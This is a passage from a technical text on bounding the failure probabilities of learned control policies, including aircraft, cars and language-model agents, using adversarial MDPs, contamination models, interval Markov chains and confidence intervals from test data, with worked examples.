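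On the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 over all starting states 40 seconds out, and 0.0473 when both aircraft began in level flight. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. For level flight, Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from various starting points. The bound was never below the simulated collision rate and stayed close to it. But the bound depends on a fixed model of how the aircraft respond, in which an aircraft told to climb or descend accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The adversarial choices do not cover an error in that percentage. The method also suits only networks with few inputs, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case.

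In the ten-decision example, suppose the network takes the fatal action only in one small corner of the abstract state, and the environment puts the system in that corner with probability 0.03 at each decision. With a single cell, the adversary can always take the fatal action, and the result is 1. If the engineer makes the corner a separate cell, the model includes the 0.03 as an ordinary transition probability. Because the network never takes the fatal action elsewhere, the result falls to the true 0.263.

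### A limited number of deviations

Another way to weaken the adversary is to leave every action available but allow at most k departures from the surrogate in one run. Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, do this by adding a counter to the state. A state of the new model is a pair (s, i), where i is the number of deviations left. Without a time limit, and with σ(s) for the surrogate's action, the highest failure probability is

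W(s, i) = max { Σ T(s, σ(s), s′) · W(s′, i), maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · W(s′, i − 1) }

The first option lets the surrogate's action through, and the second replaces it and uses up one deviation. When i = 0, only the first option is available. The state space grows by a factor of at most k + 1, apart from bookkeeping states.

Grover and colleagues use this construction to find a strategy's breaking point, the smallest number of deviations that makes it miss its requirement. They argue that random noise hides fragile decisions by averaging over them, while assuming a full adversary is so pessimistic that it can needlessly rule out efficient routes. In their example, a drone flies to a target in wind. A route close to trees and a route with more clearance both succeed in calm air, but one gust can make the first fail. Counting deviations distinguishes the two routes without an estimate of how often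 gusts occur. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) had already counted disturbances in this way for games without probabilities.

When the model is probabilistic, an adversary's deviations can be counted as a maximum per run or as an average across runs. In one of Grover and colleagues' examples, a strategy must reach its goal with probability above 0.4. An adversary can prevent this with two deviations per run but not with one, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. An adversary that randomizes needs only 1.1 deviations on average, always deviating in the first state and deviating with probability 0.2 in the second. The average suits settings where disturbances are frequent, but it can hide rare runs in which a few disturbances cause failure.

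In the ten-decision example, one deviation is enough to cause failure, so the failure probability is 1 even at k = 1. The count is more informative when a system can recover from a single error. For example, if the system fails only when it takes the fatal action a second time, the failure probability is 0 with one deviation and 1 with two.

The figure for k deviations is not by itself a bound for the learned policy, which may deviate more often than that. Adding the probability of doing so makes it one:

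P(failure) ≤ W(start, k) + P(the policy deviates more than k times)

In the two-strike variant, the true policy departs from the surrogate in 5% of decisions, and the probability of more than one departure in ten decisions is 0.086. The true policy's failure probability is therefore at most 0 + 0.086. The true value is lower, at 0.035, because some departures are harmless.

### Taking over with a fixed probability

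The contamination model limits how often the adversary acts by chance instead of by a count. At each decision the system follows the surrogate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the adversary picks the action:

π(a | s) = (1 − ε) · σ(a | s) + ε · ν(a | s)

Here ν is any probability distribution over actions, and the adversary may change it from state to state and from step to step. Uniform noise is the special case in which ν gives every action the same probability. For a surrogate with one action per state, the highest failure probability is

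F(s, k) = (1 − ε) · Σ T(s, σ(s), s′) · F(s′, k − 1) + ε · maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · F(s′, k − 1)

In the ten-decision example with ε = 0.05, the adversary uses every opportunity to take the fatal action. The system survives a decision with probability 0.95, so the failure probability is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401

This is above the true 0.263, and the lowest probability of reaching the goal, 0.599, is below the true 0.737. Both bounds hold because the true policy belongs to the model's set. When it departs from the surrogate, it takes the fatal action three times in five and a harmless one twice in five, a distribution the adversary could have chosen. An engineer can also describe the set by giving each action a probability range, from 0.95 to 1 for proceeding safely and from 0 to 0.05 for every other action.

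Contamination avoids the two main faults of uniform noise. Adding 45 harmless actions to the system leaves the result at 0.401, whereas it cut the uniform-noise figure from 0.096 to 0.010. The robot stuck in front of a closed door also no longer escapes by accident. The adversary never opens the door, so the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal is 0 however long the robot waits.

The result is conservative only if ε is large enough. If the engineer had set ε to 0.02, the model would have given 0.183, which is below the true risk. The limit must also hold at every decision, not just on average. Suppose a policy follows the surrogate for nine decisions and then takes the fatal action with probability 0.5 at the tenth. Its average rate of departure is 5%, but it fails with probability 0.5. This is more than the 0.401 that contamination allows, because the adversary can choose which action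 to substitute but cannot depart less often at some decisions in order to depart more often at a dangerous one.

The model comes from research on training, where Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) defined the probabilistic action-robust MDP in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In this MDP, an adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. The value of a policy π is the lowest expected discounted reward that any adversary policy ν can force on the mixture (1 − α)π + αν. The aim is to find a policy with the highest value, and Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy always achieves it. They also show that the problem is a special case of the robust MDP, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a given set.

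The same paper defines a second kind of adversary for continuous actions such as motor forces. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the robot carries out the blend (1 − α)a + αb. Tessler and colleagues compare the first kind of disturbance to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected. In a surrogate's error model, blending covers a policy that is always slightly off, while contamination covers one that is usually exact but occasionally very wrong.

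Later work made the training more efficient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, gave an algorithm for tasks of fixed length that needs close to the smallest possible number of training runs. They also wrote out the equation for the value of a fixed policy, which is the part that verification can use. With h for the current step, ρ for the adversary's share and Q(s, a) for the worst-case value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there,

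V_h(s) = (1 − ρ) · Σ π(a | s) · Q_h(s, a) + ρ · minₐ Q_h(s, a)

If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, V at the start is the guaranteed probability of reaching it. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers continuous actions that an adversary can shift by a limited amount. Its method estimates how a policy performs against its worst adversary without training that adversary as a separate network.

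All three papers use the adversary to produce better policies. Verification uses the same model of the adversary but keeps the policy fixed, and it cannot rely on the worst-case estimates from training. Nie and colleagues, for example, estimate the worst case with a neural network and search for the worst shift by following gradients, which may miss it. An approximate adversary may be good enough for training, but it is weaker than the real worst case, so it can underestimate the risk.

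### How far a policy can drift from its surrogate

Engineers can also bound the error without building an adversarial model at all, if they know how close the policy is to its surrogate. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the ten-decision example it is

½ · (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.05

If this distance is at most ε at every step, whatever the history, then the probability of any property determined by the first T steps differs between the policy and the surrogate by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. This is the same bound as for uniform noise.

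The proof couples the two systems, meaning that it runs them side by side with shared randomness. At each step, the smaller of the two systems' probabilities for each action, summed over all actions, is at least 1 − ε. With probability equal to that sum, the proof draws one action in proportion to these smaller values and gives it to both systems. Otherwise, it draws each system's action separately from what is left of that system's distribution. Each system, viewed alone, still acts with its correct probabilities. The systems also share the environment's random outcomes, so as long as their actions have agreed, they have the same history and the assumption applies again at the next step. They therefore agree on all T actions with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. When they do, either both fail or neither does, so only the remaining runs can make their failure probabilities differ.

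*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which describes how to train policies in small, controlled updates, uses this coupling to bound how much an update can change the expected reward. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the same bound for pairs of Markov chains whose states match up to an error of ε, and showed that no smaller bound can hold in general. In their example, one chain never reaches a certain state, while the other moves there with probability ε at every step. The ten-decision system would behave the same way if all the policy's departures were fatal.

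| Distance ε per step | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 | > 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.994 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |

When the bound is small, it is roughly ε times T. It passes one half when T reaches about 0.7/ε and soon afterwards allows almost any failure probability. To certify an error of at most 0.01 over a thousand steps, an engineer would have to show that the policy stays within about 0.00001 of its surrogate, which is very hard to show for any learned system. The batch effect that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in a language model changed about 0.19% of token choices. Even if 0.19% were a guaranteed limit after every history rather than an average, the bound for a 500-token answer would be 0.61.

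The actual error is often much smaller than the bound. Bian and Abate computed the chance of two rainy days in a row within three days, using a weather model that grouped humidity into 1,000 bands. Their error bound was 0.003, and the actual error was 0.0004. The contamination model can also give a tighter result than the general bound, because it accounts for the deviations' consequences. In the two-strike variant with ε = 0.05, the surrogate never fails, so the general bound allows a failure probability of 0.401. The contamination model gives 0.086, because its adversary needs two opportunities.

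As Liu and colleagues note, every policy in the contamination set at level ε lies within distance ε of the surrogate. If the surrogate has one action per state, the set also contains every policy within that distance, but if the surrogate acts at random, the set misses some. Suppose the surrogate picks each of two actions with probability 0.5 and the real policy picks them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The distance is 0.05, but contamination with ε = 0.05 never lets either probability fall below 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The real policy is therefore outside the set, and the worst case over the set may be optimistic for it.

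*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives three states whose behaviour differs by at most ε per step but which eventually reach a goal with probabilities 0, ½ and 1. For unlimited horizons, the paper discusses another bound, which is ε times the expected number of steps until the run either reaches the goal or enters a state from which the goal is impossible. If ε is 0.001 and runs under the surrogate last 20 steps on average, the probabilities differ by at most 0.02, even if a few runs last thousands of steps. This bound requires that the goal be impossible from the same states under the policy and the surrogate. The robot at the closed door violates this condition if the real policy sometimes opens the door, because the goal is then impossible under the surrogate and certain under the policy.

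### Hostile policies and hidden information

The adversary is only a device for computing the maximum failure probability. Engineers sometimes object to treating a learned policy's choices as hostile, since nobody trained the collision-avoidance network to look for collisions. But if the real policy is in the set, its failure probability cannot exceed the maximum, whatever caused its errors. The 0.401 in the ten-decision example is an upper bound on the risk, not a prediction that 40% of runs will fail.

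The objection does apply to anyone who reads the limit as an estimate. Suppose one policy departs from its surrogate in 5% of decisions, always harmlessly, and another departs in 3%, always fatally. With ε set to each policy's own rate, contamination gives a worst-case failure probability of 0.401 for the first and 0.263 for the second. The second policy does fail with that probability, but the first never fails, so ranking them by worst case would favour the dangerous one. To estimate the actual risk, an engineer needs to know which actions the policy takes when it departs.

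A narrower complaint is that the adversary has more information than a learned policy would. Under Piribauer's definition, the standard one, a scheduler may base each choice on the full sequence of past states and actions and on everything in the current state of the model, but not on future random outcomes. A learned policy has only the information in its sensor readings or its prompt. The worst case may therefore depend on a coincidence that no real policy could bring about on purpose.

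For example, suppose a coin toss places a hazard behind one of two doors, and the robot, which cannot detect the hazard, must go through one of them. An unrestricted scheduler can base its choice on the full state, including the hazard's position, so it can choose the hazardous door every time, giving a failure probability of 1. Any rule that uses only the robot's observations fails with probability 0.5. If the model checker considers only schedulers that follow such rules, the bound falls from 1 to 0.5 and is still conservative.

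If schedulers can use only observations, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to analyse. With a time limit, the worst case may depend on the whole sequence of observations, and the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some observation-based scheduler pushes the failure probability above a given threshold. The engineer also has to be right about what the policy can observe. If a draught under one of the doors reveals the hazard, a policy could learn to respond to it, and 0.5 would no longer be a safe figure.

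Forbidding the adversary memory is a different restriction, and a riskier one when the policy has memory. In a finite model, it makes no difference if the adversary is unlimited and the failure property has no time limit, because some memoryless scheduler achieves the worst case. It can matter when deviations are limited. Grover and colleagues give an example in which three deviations break a strategy only if the adversary keeps track of how many it has left. Someone who considered only memoryless adversaries would wrongly conclude that the strategy withstands three deviations.

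## Interval Markov chains: ranges of probability in place of single numbers

### A range for each transition

The contamination model sets the same limit on every wrong action, because the adversary may assign all of ε to whichever one is worst. Engineers often know more, for example that a policy takes one action in 2% to 4% of its decisions and another in at most 1%. An interval Markov chain can include this knowledge because it gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

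Each pair of states s and s′ has a lower limit l(s, s′) and an upper limit u(s, s′). The model stands for every Markov chain whose probabilities P satisfy

l(s, s′) ≤ P(s, s′) ≤ u(s, s′) and Σ P(s, s′) = 1

where the sum runs over all next states s′. At least one such chain exists only if the lower limits in each state add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. An interval MDP has a separate set of ranges for each action, so its worst case covers both the choice of action and the choice of probabilities.

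Jonsson and Larsen introduced interval Markov chains in 1991, and Givan and colleagues developed the version with actions, called bounded-parameter MDPs, in 2000. Suilen and colleagues trace the robust MDP back to these two models. Engineers now often use interval MDPs to replace a continuous system with a finite model. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car that must reach a goal region while noise disturbs its steering. The guaranteed probability of success computed on the finite model also holds for the car's continuous motion.

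Suppose an engineer knows that the policy in the ten-decision example proceeds safely with probability 0.93 to 0.97, takes the fatal action with probability 0.02 to 0.04 and deviates harmlessly with probability 0.01 to 0.03. The failure probability is then at least 1 − 0.98^10 = 0.183 and at most 1 − 0.96^10 = 0.335. The true value is 0.263, and the upper bound is closer to it than the 0.401 from contamination.

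### The worst case at a single step

That calculation was easy because only one action was dangerous. When several next states carry different risks, the adversary has to divide the probability among them. The highest failure probability with k steps left is

F(s, k) = max Σ p(s′) · F(s′, k − 1)

where the maximum is over all distributions p that fit the ranges in s. There are usually infinitely many of these, but the model checker doesn't need to search through them. Suilen and colleagues describe a sorting procedure, which works as follows for a failure probability:

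1. Sort the next states from the most dangerous to the least dangerous.
2. Give each next state its lower limit.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in sorted order, filling each state to its upper limit before moving to the next, until none is left.

Suppose the system can move to three states, from which it fails with probability 1, 0.4 and 0. The probabilities of moving to them lie in the ranges 0.01 to 0.10, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.9. The lower limits add up to 0.61, which leaves 0.39 to distribute. For the worst case, the procedure adds 0.09 to the most dangerous state and the remaining 0.30 to the second, which brings both to their upper limits and leaves the third at 0.5. For the best case, it starts with the safest state instead and adds all 0.39 there.

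| Failure probability from the next state | Range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Result | | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The worst-case failure probability is 0.10 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.26, and the best-case failure probability is 0.01 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.05. No division of the probability gives a result above 0.26, because any change to the worst-case division would have to move probability from a more dangerous state to a safer one.

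The probability of the safest state can never reach its upper limit of 0.9, because the other two states have a combined probability of at least 0.11. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) uses a rule that lowers any unreachable upper limit to 1 minus the sum of the other states' lower limits, which is 0.89 here. A matching rule raises lower limits that are too low to reach. Neither rule removes any distribution from the model, so the results stay the same.

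### Contamination as a special case

The contamination model is an interval model with a lower limit of (1 − ε) · σ(a | s) on each action's probability and no separate upper limits. The lower limits add up to 1 − ε, which leaves ε for the sorting procedure to assign. Without upper limits, the procedure assigns all of ε to the most dangerous action, as in the contamination formula.

The lower limits on the other actions imply an upper limit of ε + (1 − ε) · σ(a | s) on each action. If the engineer in the ten-decision example, with ε = 0.05, also learns that the policy deviates harmlessly in at least 1% of decisions, the fatal action can have a probability of at most 1 − 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.04. The bound over ten decisions then falls from 0.401 to 0.335, without any measurement of the fatal action itself.

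In both models, the sorting procedure is best applied to the actions, using the average risk of the states each action leads to. If the engineer first converts the ranges on actions into ranges on next states, the adversary may be able to combine next states in proportions that no mixture of actions could produce. The bound would still be conservative, but it could be higher.

When the surrogate acts at random, ranges can also extend above and below its probabilities. Contamination excluded a policy with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 when the surrogate chose evenly between two actions, but ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 include it. When there are many next states, however, separate ranges can allow a large total change. With ten equally likely next states and a margin of 0.05 on each, the adversary can shift 0.25 of the total probability by raising five of the probabilities and lowering the other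 five.

Suilen and colleagues describe an alternative, the L₁-MDP, which limits the sum of the absolute differences from a reference distribution. This sum is twice the total variation distance. The adversary moves probability equal to half the limit from the safest next states to the most dangerous one. If an engineer knows that the policy stays within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the surrogate, the adversary in this model can shift a total probability of only 0.05.

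### Calculating ranges from a network

Engineers can estimate ranges from recorded runs, or calculate them if they have access to the network. Bacci and Parker calculate the ranges for networks that output action probabilities. Their abstract states are polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides, and the sides face a fixed set of directions. Horizontal and vertical sides give rectangles, and adding diagonal sides gives octagons.

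For each region, the method first finds the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action. The network's hidden layers compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero, so the method can describe the network using linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit that indicates whether its output is zero. For each action, the method then solves two mixed-integer programs (optimisation problems with both continuous and whole-number variables), one to minimise the action's score over all points in the region and one to maximise it.

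The network turns scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. An action is most likely when its own score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible, so its upper limit is

upper(a) = e^high(a) / (e^high(a) + Σ e^low(b))

where the sum is over the other actions b. (The published formula has 1 − low(b) in place of low(b), apparently a misprint.) The lower limit swaps the roles of high and low.

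These limits are safe but can be loose, because the extreme scores may occur at different points in the region. Suppose a car's network scores accelerating between 0 and 1 across a region and always scores braking 1 higher. The car then accelerates with probability 0.27 everywhere. But the calculation gives a range from 0.12 to 0.50, because it combines the lowest score for accelerating with the highest for braking to get the lower limit, and the highest for accelerating with the lowest for braking to get the upper limit.

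The method narrows the ranges by splitting the region until no action's range is wider than a chosen threshold. To save time, it first evaluates the network at 1,000 random points. If the probabilities at these points already differ by more than the threshold, it splits the region without solving any programs. It chooses the cut that best separates points with high and low probabilities for an action, and rejects very thin slices because they would multiply the number of regions.

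Each piece of a split region becomes one choice in an interval MDP. The adversary picks the piece and then the action probabilities within that piece's ranges. For each piece and action, the method also calculates a region that contains every state the system could move to.

We can prove by induction on the number of steps left that this model's highest failure probability is at least as high as the real one. With no steps left, an abstract state counts as a failure if any real state in it is one, so the bound holds. With more steps left, the adversary can always pick the piece that contains the real state and use the policy's true probabilities there, since they lie within the ranges. Every real next state lies in the model's corresponding next region, where the bound already holds for one step fewer. The adversary's maximum is therefore at least as high as the real failure probability.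 Bacci and Parker's proof sets every transition to its upper limit at once, although these limits can add up to more than 1. Using the policy's true probabilities avoids this problem and proves the same theorem.

The experiments cover three control tasks and use networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units each. In the cruise-control task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The following car starts 3 to 10 metres behind at 26 to 32 metres per second, and at each step the policy either accelerates or brakes. Failure means passing the car in front within seven steps. Bacci and Parker analysed the same policy with three kinds of region and two thresholds for splitting them. They also tried merging, which saves work by replacing a new region with an earlier one that contains it.

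| Shape of regions | Threshold 0.5, merging | Threshold 0.33, merging | Threshold 0.5, no merging | Threshold 0.33, no merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.17 (64 min) | 0.040 (176 min) |
| Octagons | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.12 (52 min) | 0.031 (152 min) |
| General polyhedra | 0.53 (34 min) | 0.47 (70 min) | 0.16 (48 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |

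The policy's true failure probability is at most 0.031 in every cell of the table. The bounds differ only because of the model, which had 3,776 abstract states for the bound of 0.62 and 16,899 for the bound of 0.031. If the requirement were a failure probability of at most 0.1, five of the twelve analyses would show that the policy meets it, and the other seven would be inconclusive. Ranking two policies by such bounds is therefore risky unless the analyses are equally precise, and even then one policy may be harder to bound than the other.

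The general polyhedra had sides chosen to follow the network's decision boundaries, but they usually did worse than octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that the polyhedra grouped large areas together, which eventually overlapped with the unsafe region. In the bouncing-ball task with the larger set of starting positions, rectangles with merging gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure within 20 steps, even though octagons proved that the policy could not fail in that time.

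The time horizons were short because the models grew quickly. Within a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker could usually check at most 20 steps for the ball, seven for the car and six for an inverted pendulum. Most of the time went into building the model rather than solving it.

### Ranges from grouped states

The same idea applies when the engineer already has an exact but very large Markov chain. Zacchia Lun and colleagues collect its states into groups and find the lowest and highest probability with which any member moves to each group. In one of their examples, four states move to three groups with these probabilities:

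| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| State 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| State 3 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| State 4 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Range | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.26 |

The ranges also allow probabilities of 0.44, 0.34 and 0.22, which no state has and no mixture of the four states could produce. Such extra distributions loosen the bound, so Zacchia Lun and colleagues replace the full ranges with narrower central ones that stay closer to all the members. The narrower ranges no longer contain every member's probabilities, so the result is a bound only once a separate allowance for error is added.

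Replacing a group with single probabilities can be much worse. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives counterexamples for one such method. The highest probability of reaching a target falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in one simplified model and rises to 1 from a lower true value in another. The paper proves that the method's error can be arbitrarily large, whereas the interval version of the method always gives valid upper and lower bounds.

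### Probabilities fixed once or chosen at every visit

A range can be read in two ways: the adversary either chooses one probability for the whole run or may choose again each time the system returns to the same state. Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017) call these readings "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step" in *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*. Jonsson and Larsen's original definition used the at-every-step reading, which allows more behaviours.

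Bart and colleagues prove that both readings give the same highest and lowest probabilities of ever reaching a given set of states. Without a time limit, the possible futures from a state are the same on every visit, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice.

With a step limit, what can still happen depends on how many steps are left, so the two readings can differ. Suppose a system in state s moves to A or B, and the adversary chooses the probability of each move. From A, the system fails with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays safe forever. From B, it fails with probability 0.4 and otherwise returns to s. Each move takes one step and the limit is four, so the system can pass through A or B at most twice.

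If the adversary can choose at every visit, it sends the system to B first, because B offers a second chance to cause failure. If the system returns to s, only two steps remain, so the adversary sends it to A, which is now more dangerous. The failure probability is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

If the adversary must fix the split in advance, let x be the probability of going to B on each visit. The failure probability is

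(0.5 − 0.1x) · (1 + 0.6x) = 0.5 + 0.2x − 0.06x²

This has a maximum of 0.64, at x = 1. Without a step limit, always going to B causes failure with probability 1 under both readings, as the theorem implies.

Suilen and colleagues write that the distinction matters only in models with cycles and an infinite horizon. This is true of a step-limited model if its states include the step count, as in the construction Riccardi and colleagues describe as standard. State s with four steps left and state s with two steps left are then separate states, each with its own ranges, so even a fixed choice can differ between them. But if the model doesn't count steps, the readings can give different results within four steps.

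The right reading depends on where the range comes from. If it comes from grouping states, the policy may be at a different point in the group on each visit, with different action probabilities, so Bacci and Parker's theorem needs an adversary that can choose again every time. If the range instead represents one fixed but unknown probability, the once-and-for-all reading is more accurate. Letting the adversary choose at every visit is still conservative then, because it could repeat the same choice. Choosing at every visit also covers a policy with memory, provided the policy's probabilities stay within the ranges after every history.

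Letting the adversary choose probabilities at every visit also makes the computation easier, because the sorting procedure handles one step at a time. If the probabilities are chosen once and kept fixed, a problem with a step limit requires maximising a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of visits. Both readings give 0.335 in the ten-decision example, because the adversary's best choice is always to make the fatal action as likely as possible.

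### Ranges that depend on each other

Interval models also let the probabilities in different states vary independently, a property called rectangularity. The set of allowed transition probabilities is then the product of a separate set for each state, or for each state and action in an MDP. This independence makes the calculation fast, but it can make the results much more pessimistic when the same unknown affects several states.

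Suppose a robot passes through two corridors. The first has a drop on the left and the second has a drop on the right. The robot's network has a steering bias that nobody has measured. In each corridor it veers too far left with probability x and too far right with probability 0.1 − x, where x is the same in both and lies between 0 and 0.1. The probability of falling is

1 − (1 − x) · (0.9 + x) = 0.1 − 0.1x + x²

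which is never more than 0.1. An interval model includes only the range from 0 to 0.1 for each corridor. The adversary can then make the robot veer left in the first corridor and right in the second, giving a failure probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. No single value of x could cause this.

An engineer can recover most of the difference by dividing the range of x into slices and building an interval model for each. If x lies between 0 and 0.01, the robot falls with probability at most 0.01 in the first corridor and 0.1 in the second, or 0.109 overall. With ten equal slices, the highest bound is also 0.109, and it is valid for the whole range because the true x lies in one of the slices. But the number of models grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so six unknowns with ten slices each would require a million models.

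The link between the corridors lowers the risk only if x stays the same throughout the run. If the adversary could choose the bias separately for each corridor, the worst case would be 0.19 again. This kind of drift is plausible for a network whose inputs change along the way, so the engineer has to justify the assumption that x is constant.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows how much harder the calculation is without rectangularity. It considers sets of probabilities defined by linear inequalities, which include intervals, and its results are about the expected discounted reward, a total in which later rewards count for less. If the sets are independent for each state and action, a single linear program evaluates a fixed memoryless, deterministic policy exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the model.

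Finding the best policy is harder, though verifying a fixed policy does not require it. Pérez shows that deciding whether any policy reaches a required worst-case value is in NP, meaning that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is also at least as hard as solving parity games, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. If the probabilities for different actions in the same state depend on each other, Pérez shows only that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes all of NP.

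Without any independence between states, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a proof adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. The proof uses a model with only one action, so there is no policy to design. An adversary chooses the transition probabilities to keep the system away from its starting state for as long as possible. The probabilities of entering each state, like those of leaving it, must add up to 1, which ties all the states together. Computing how long the adversary can keep the system away also determines whether a network of one-way streets has a route that visits every junction once and returns to the start, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

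The difficulty is that the usual calculation finds the worst probabilities for each state separately. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) explains that, without rectangularity, the equation behind this calculation typically fails. In the corridor example, the calculation would pick x = 0.1 in the first corridor and x = 0 in the second.

Some linked sets are still easy to handle. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) examines sets of two complete transition models. Finding the best non-randomised policy for such a pair is NP-hard, but evaluating a fixed policy only requires solving two systems of linear equations, one per model. A verifier with a short list of possible versions of a policy can therefore check each one and take the worst result. This result is exact for the listed versions but does not cover others.

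### Transitions missing from the model

An interval model is conservative only if it includes every transition that the real system can make. Bart and colleagues treat a missing transition as one whose range is 0 to 0, so the adversary can't use it. Suppose the engineer in the ten-decision example leaves out the fatal action because they have never seen it. The computed failure probability is then 0, while the true value is 0.263. Widening the ranges for proceeding safely and deviating harmlessly, even to 0 to 1, doesn't fix this because neither transition leads to failure.

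The model can also understate the risk if it includes the transition but sets its upper limit too low. If the probability of a fatal action ranges from 0 to 0.001 at each decision, the upper bound on the probability of failure over ten decisions is only about 0.01. However, without a time limit, any upper limit above zero raises the worst-case failure probability to 1, just as any amount of uniform noise would.

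Lower limits of zero are also a problem, because many algorithms require each transition either to be impossible or to have a lower limit above zero, so that every chain in the model has the same possible moves. Suilen and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of an interval MDP, though they note that other methods can do without it. Bacci and Parker's definition also includes it, and softmax satisfies it by giving every action a positive probability.

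The requirement that lower limits be above 0 can make a result optimistic if nobody knows whether a transition exists. If the robot at the closed door opens it with a probability between 0 and 0.05 at each step, its guaranteed probability of ever getting through is 0. Raising the lower limit to 0.0001 just to satisfy the software changes this to 1.

One remedy for missing transitions is to add a state for everything the model leaves out. *DARSY* (2026), a tool for systems with unknown dynamics, uses a small batch of samples to choose likely next regions and a second batch to set the probability ranges. It sends the remaining probability to a sink state, from which the system can never complete its task. This can only lower the computed probability of success, so the guarantee remains conservative.

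Another approach is to work out which transitions are possible before estimating how likely they are. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for systems with known linear dynamics, using the equations to find the possible transitions and samples only to estimate their probabilities. When the engineer knows only how quickly the dynamics can vary, the paper's second algorithm deliberately overestimates where the system can go. It may therefore include transitions that appear in no sample, with probability ranges that start at zero.

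Bacci and Parker's method for learned policies avoids omissions by analysing every point in a region and every action the network can output. This is harder for a language-model agent, which can write text that matches none of the actions in the formal model. The formal model therefore needs an extra transition for unlisted outputs. Unless someone can show that these outputs are harmless, the transition must lead to failure to keep the bound on the failure probability conservative.

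## Intervals estimated from test data

### From counts to a range

An engineer needs a network's weights to calculate its probability ranges. If the policy is a language model that only its vendor can inspect, or a network that reads camera images, the engineer can usually only run it and record the results. They assign each recorded decision to an abstract state, count how often each action occurs in each state, and turn the counts into ranges for an interval model. The model checker then computes the worst case over these ranges as it would over calculated ones.

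Using the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, instead of estimating intervals, can make the computed failure probability too low. Suppose the engineer in the ten-decision example records 30 decisions. The true policy takes the fatal action with probability 0.03, so the record contains no fatal action with probability 0.97^30 = 0.40. In that case, the observed frequency and the computed failure probability are both 0, while the true failure probability is 0.263.

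A confidence interval contains every rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, makes this precise. Suppose an action occurs x times in n independent decisions, and the engineer permits a probability of error α, such as 0.05. The lower limit l and the upper limit u are the rates that satisfy

P(x or more occurrences in n decisions, at rate l) = α / 2

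P(x or fewer occurrences in n decisions, at rate u) = α / 2

The lower limit is 0 if the action never occurs, and the upper limit is 1 if it always does. An engineer who needs only an upper limit can use all of α in the second equation. For an action that never occurred, this gives (1 − u)^n = α, and so

u = 1 − α^(1/n)

After 30 decisions without a fatal action, the upper limit on the probability of a fatal action per decision is 0.095 at 95% confidence. The probability of failure within ten decisions is then at most 1 − 0.905^10 = 0.63.

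| Decisions recorded | Fatal actions seen | Upper limit per decision | Upper limit over ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.095 |
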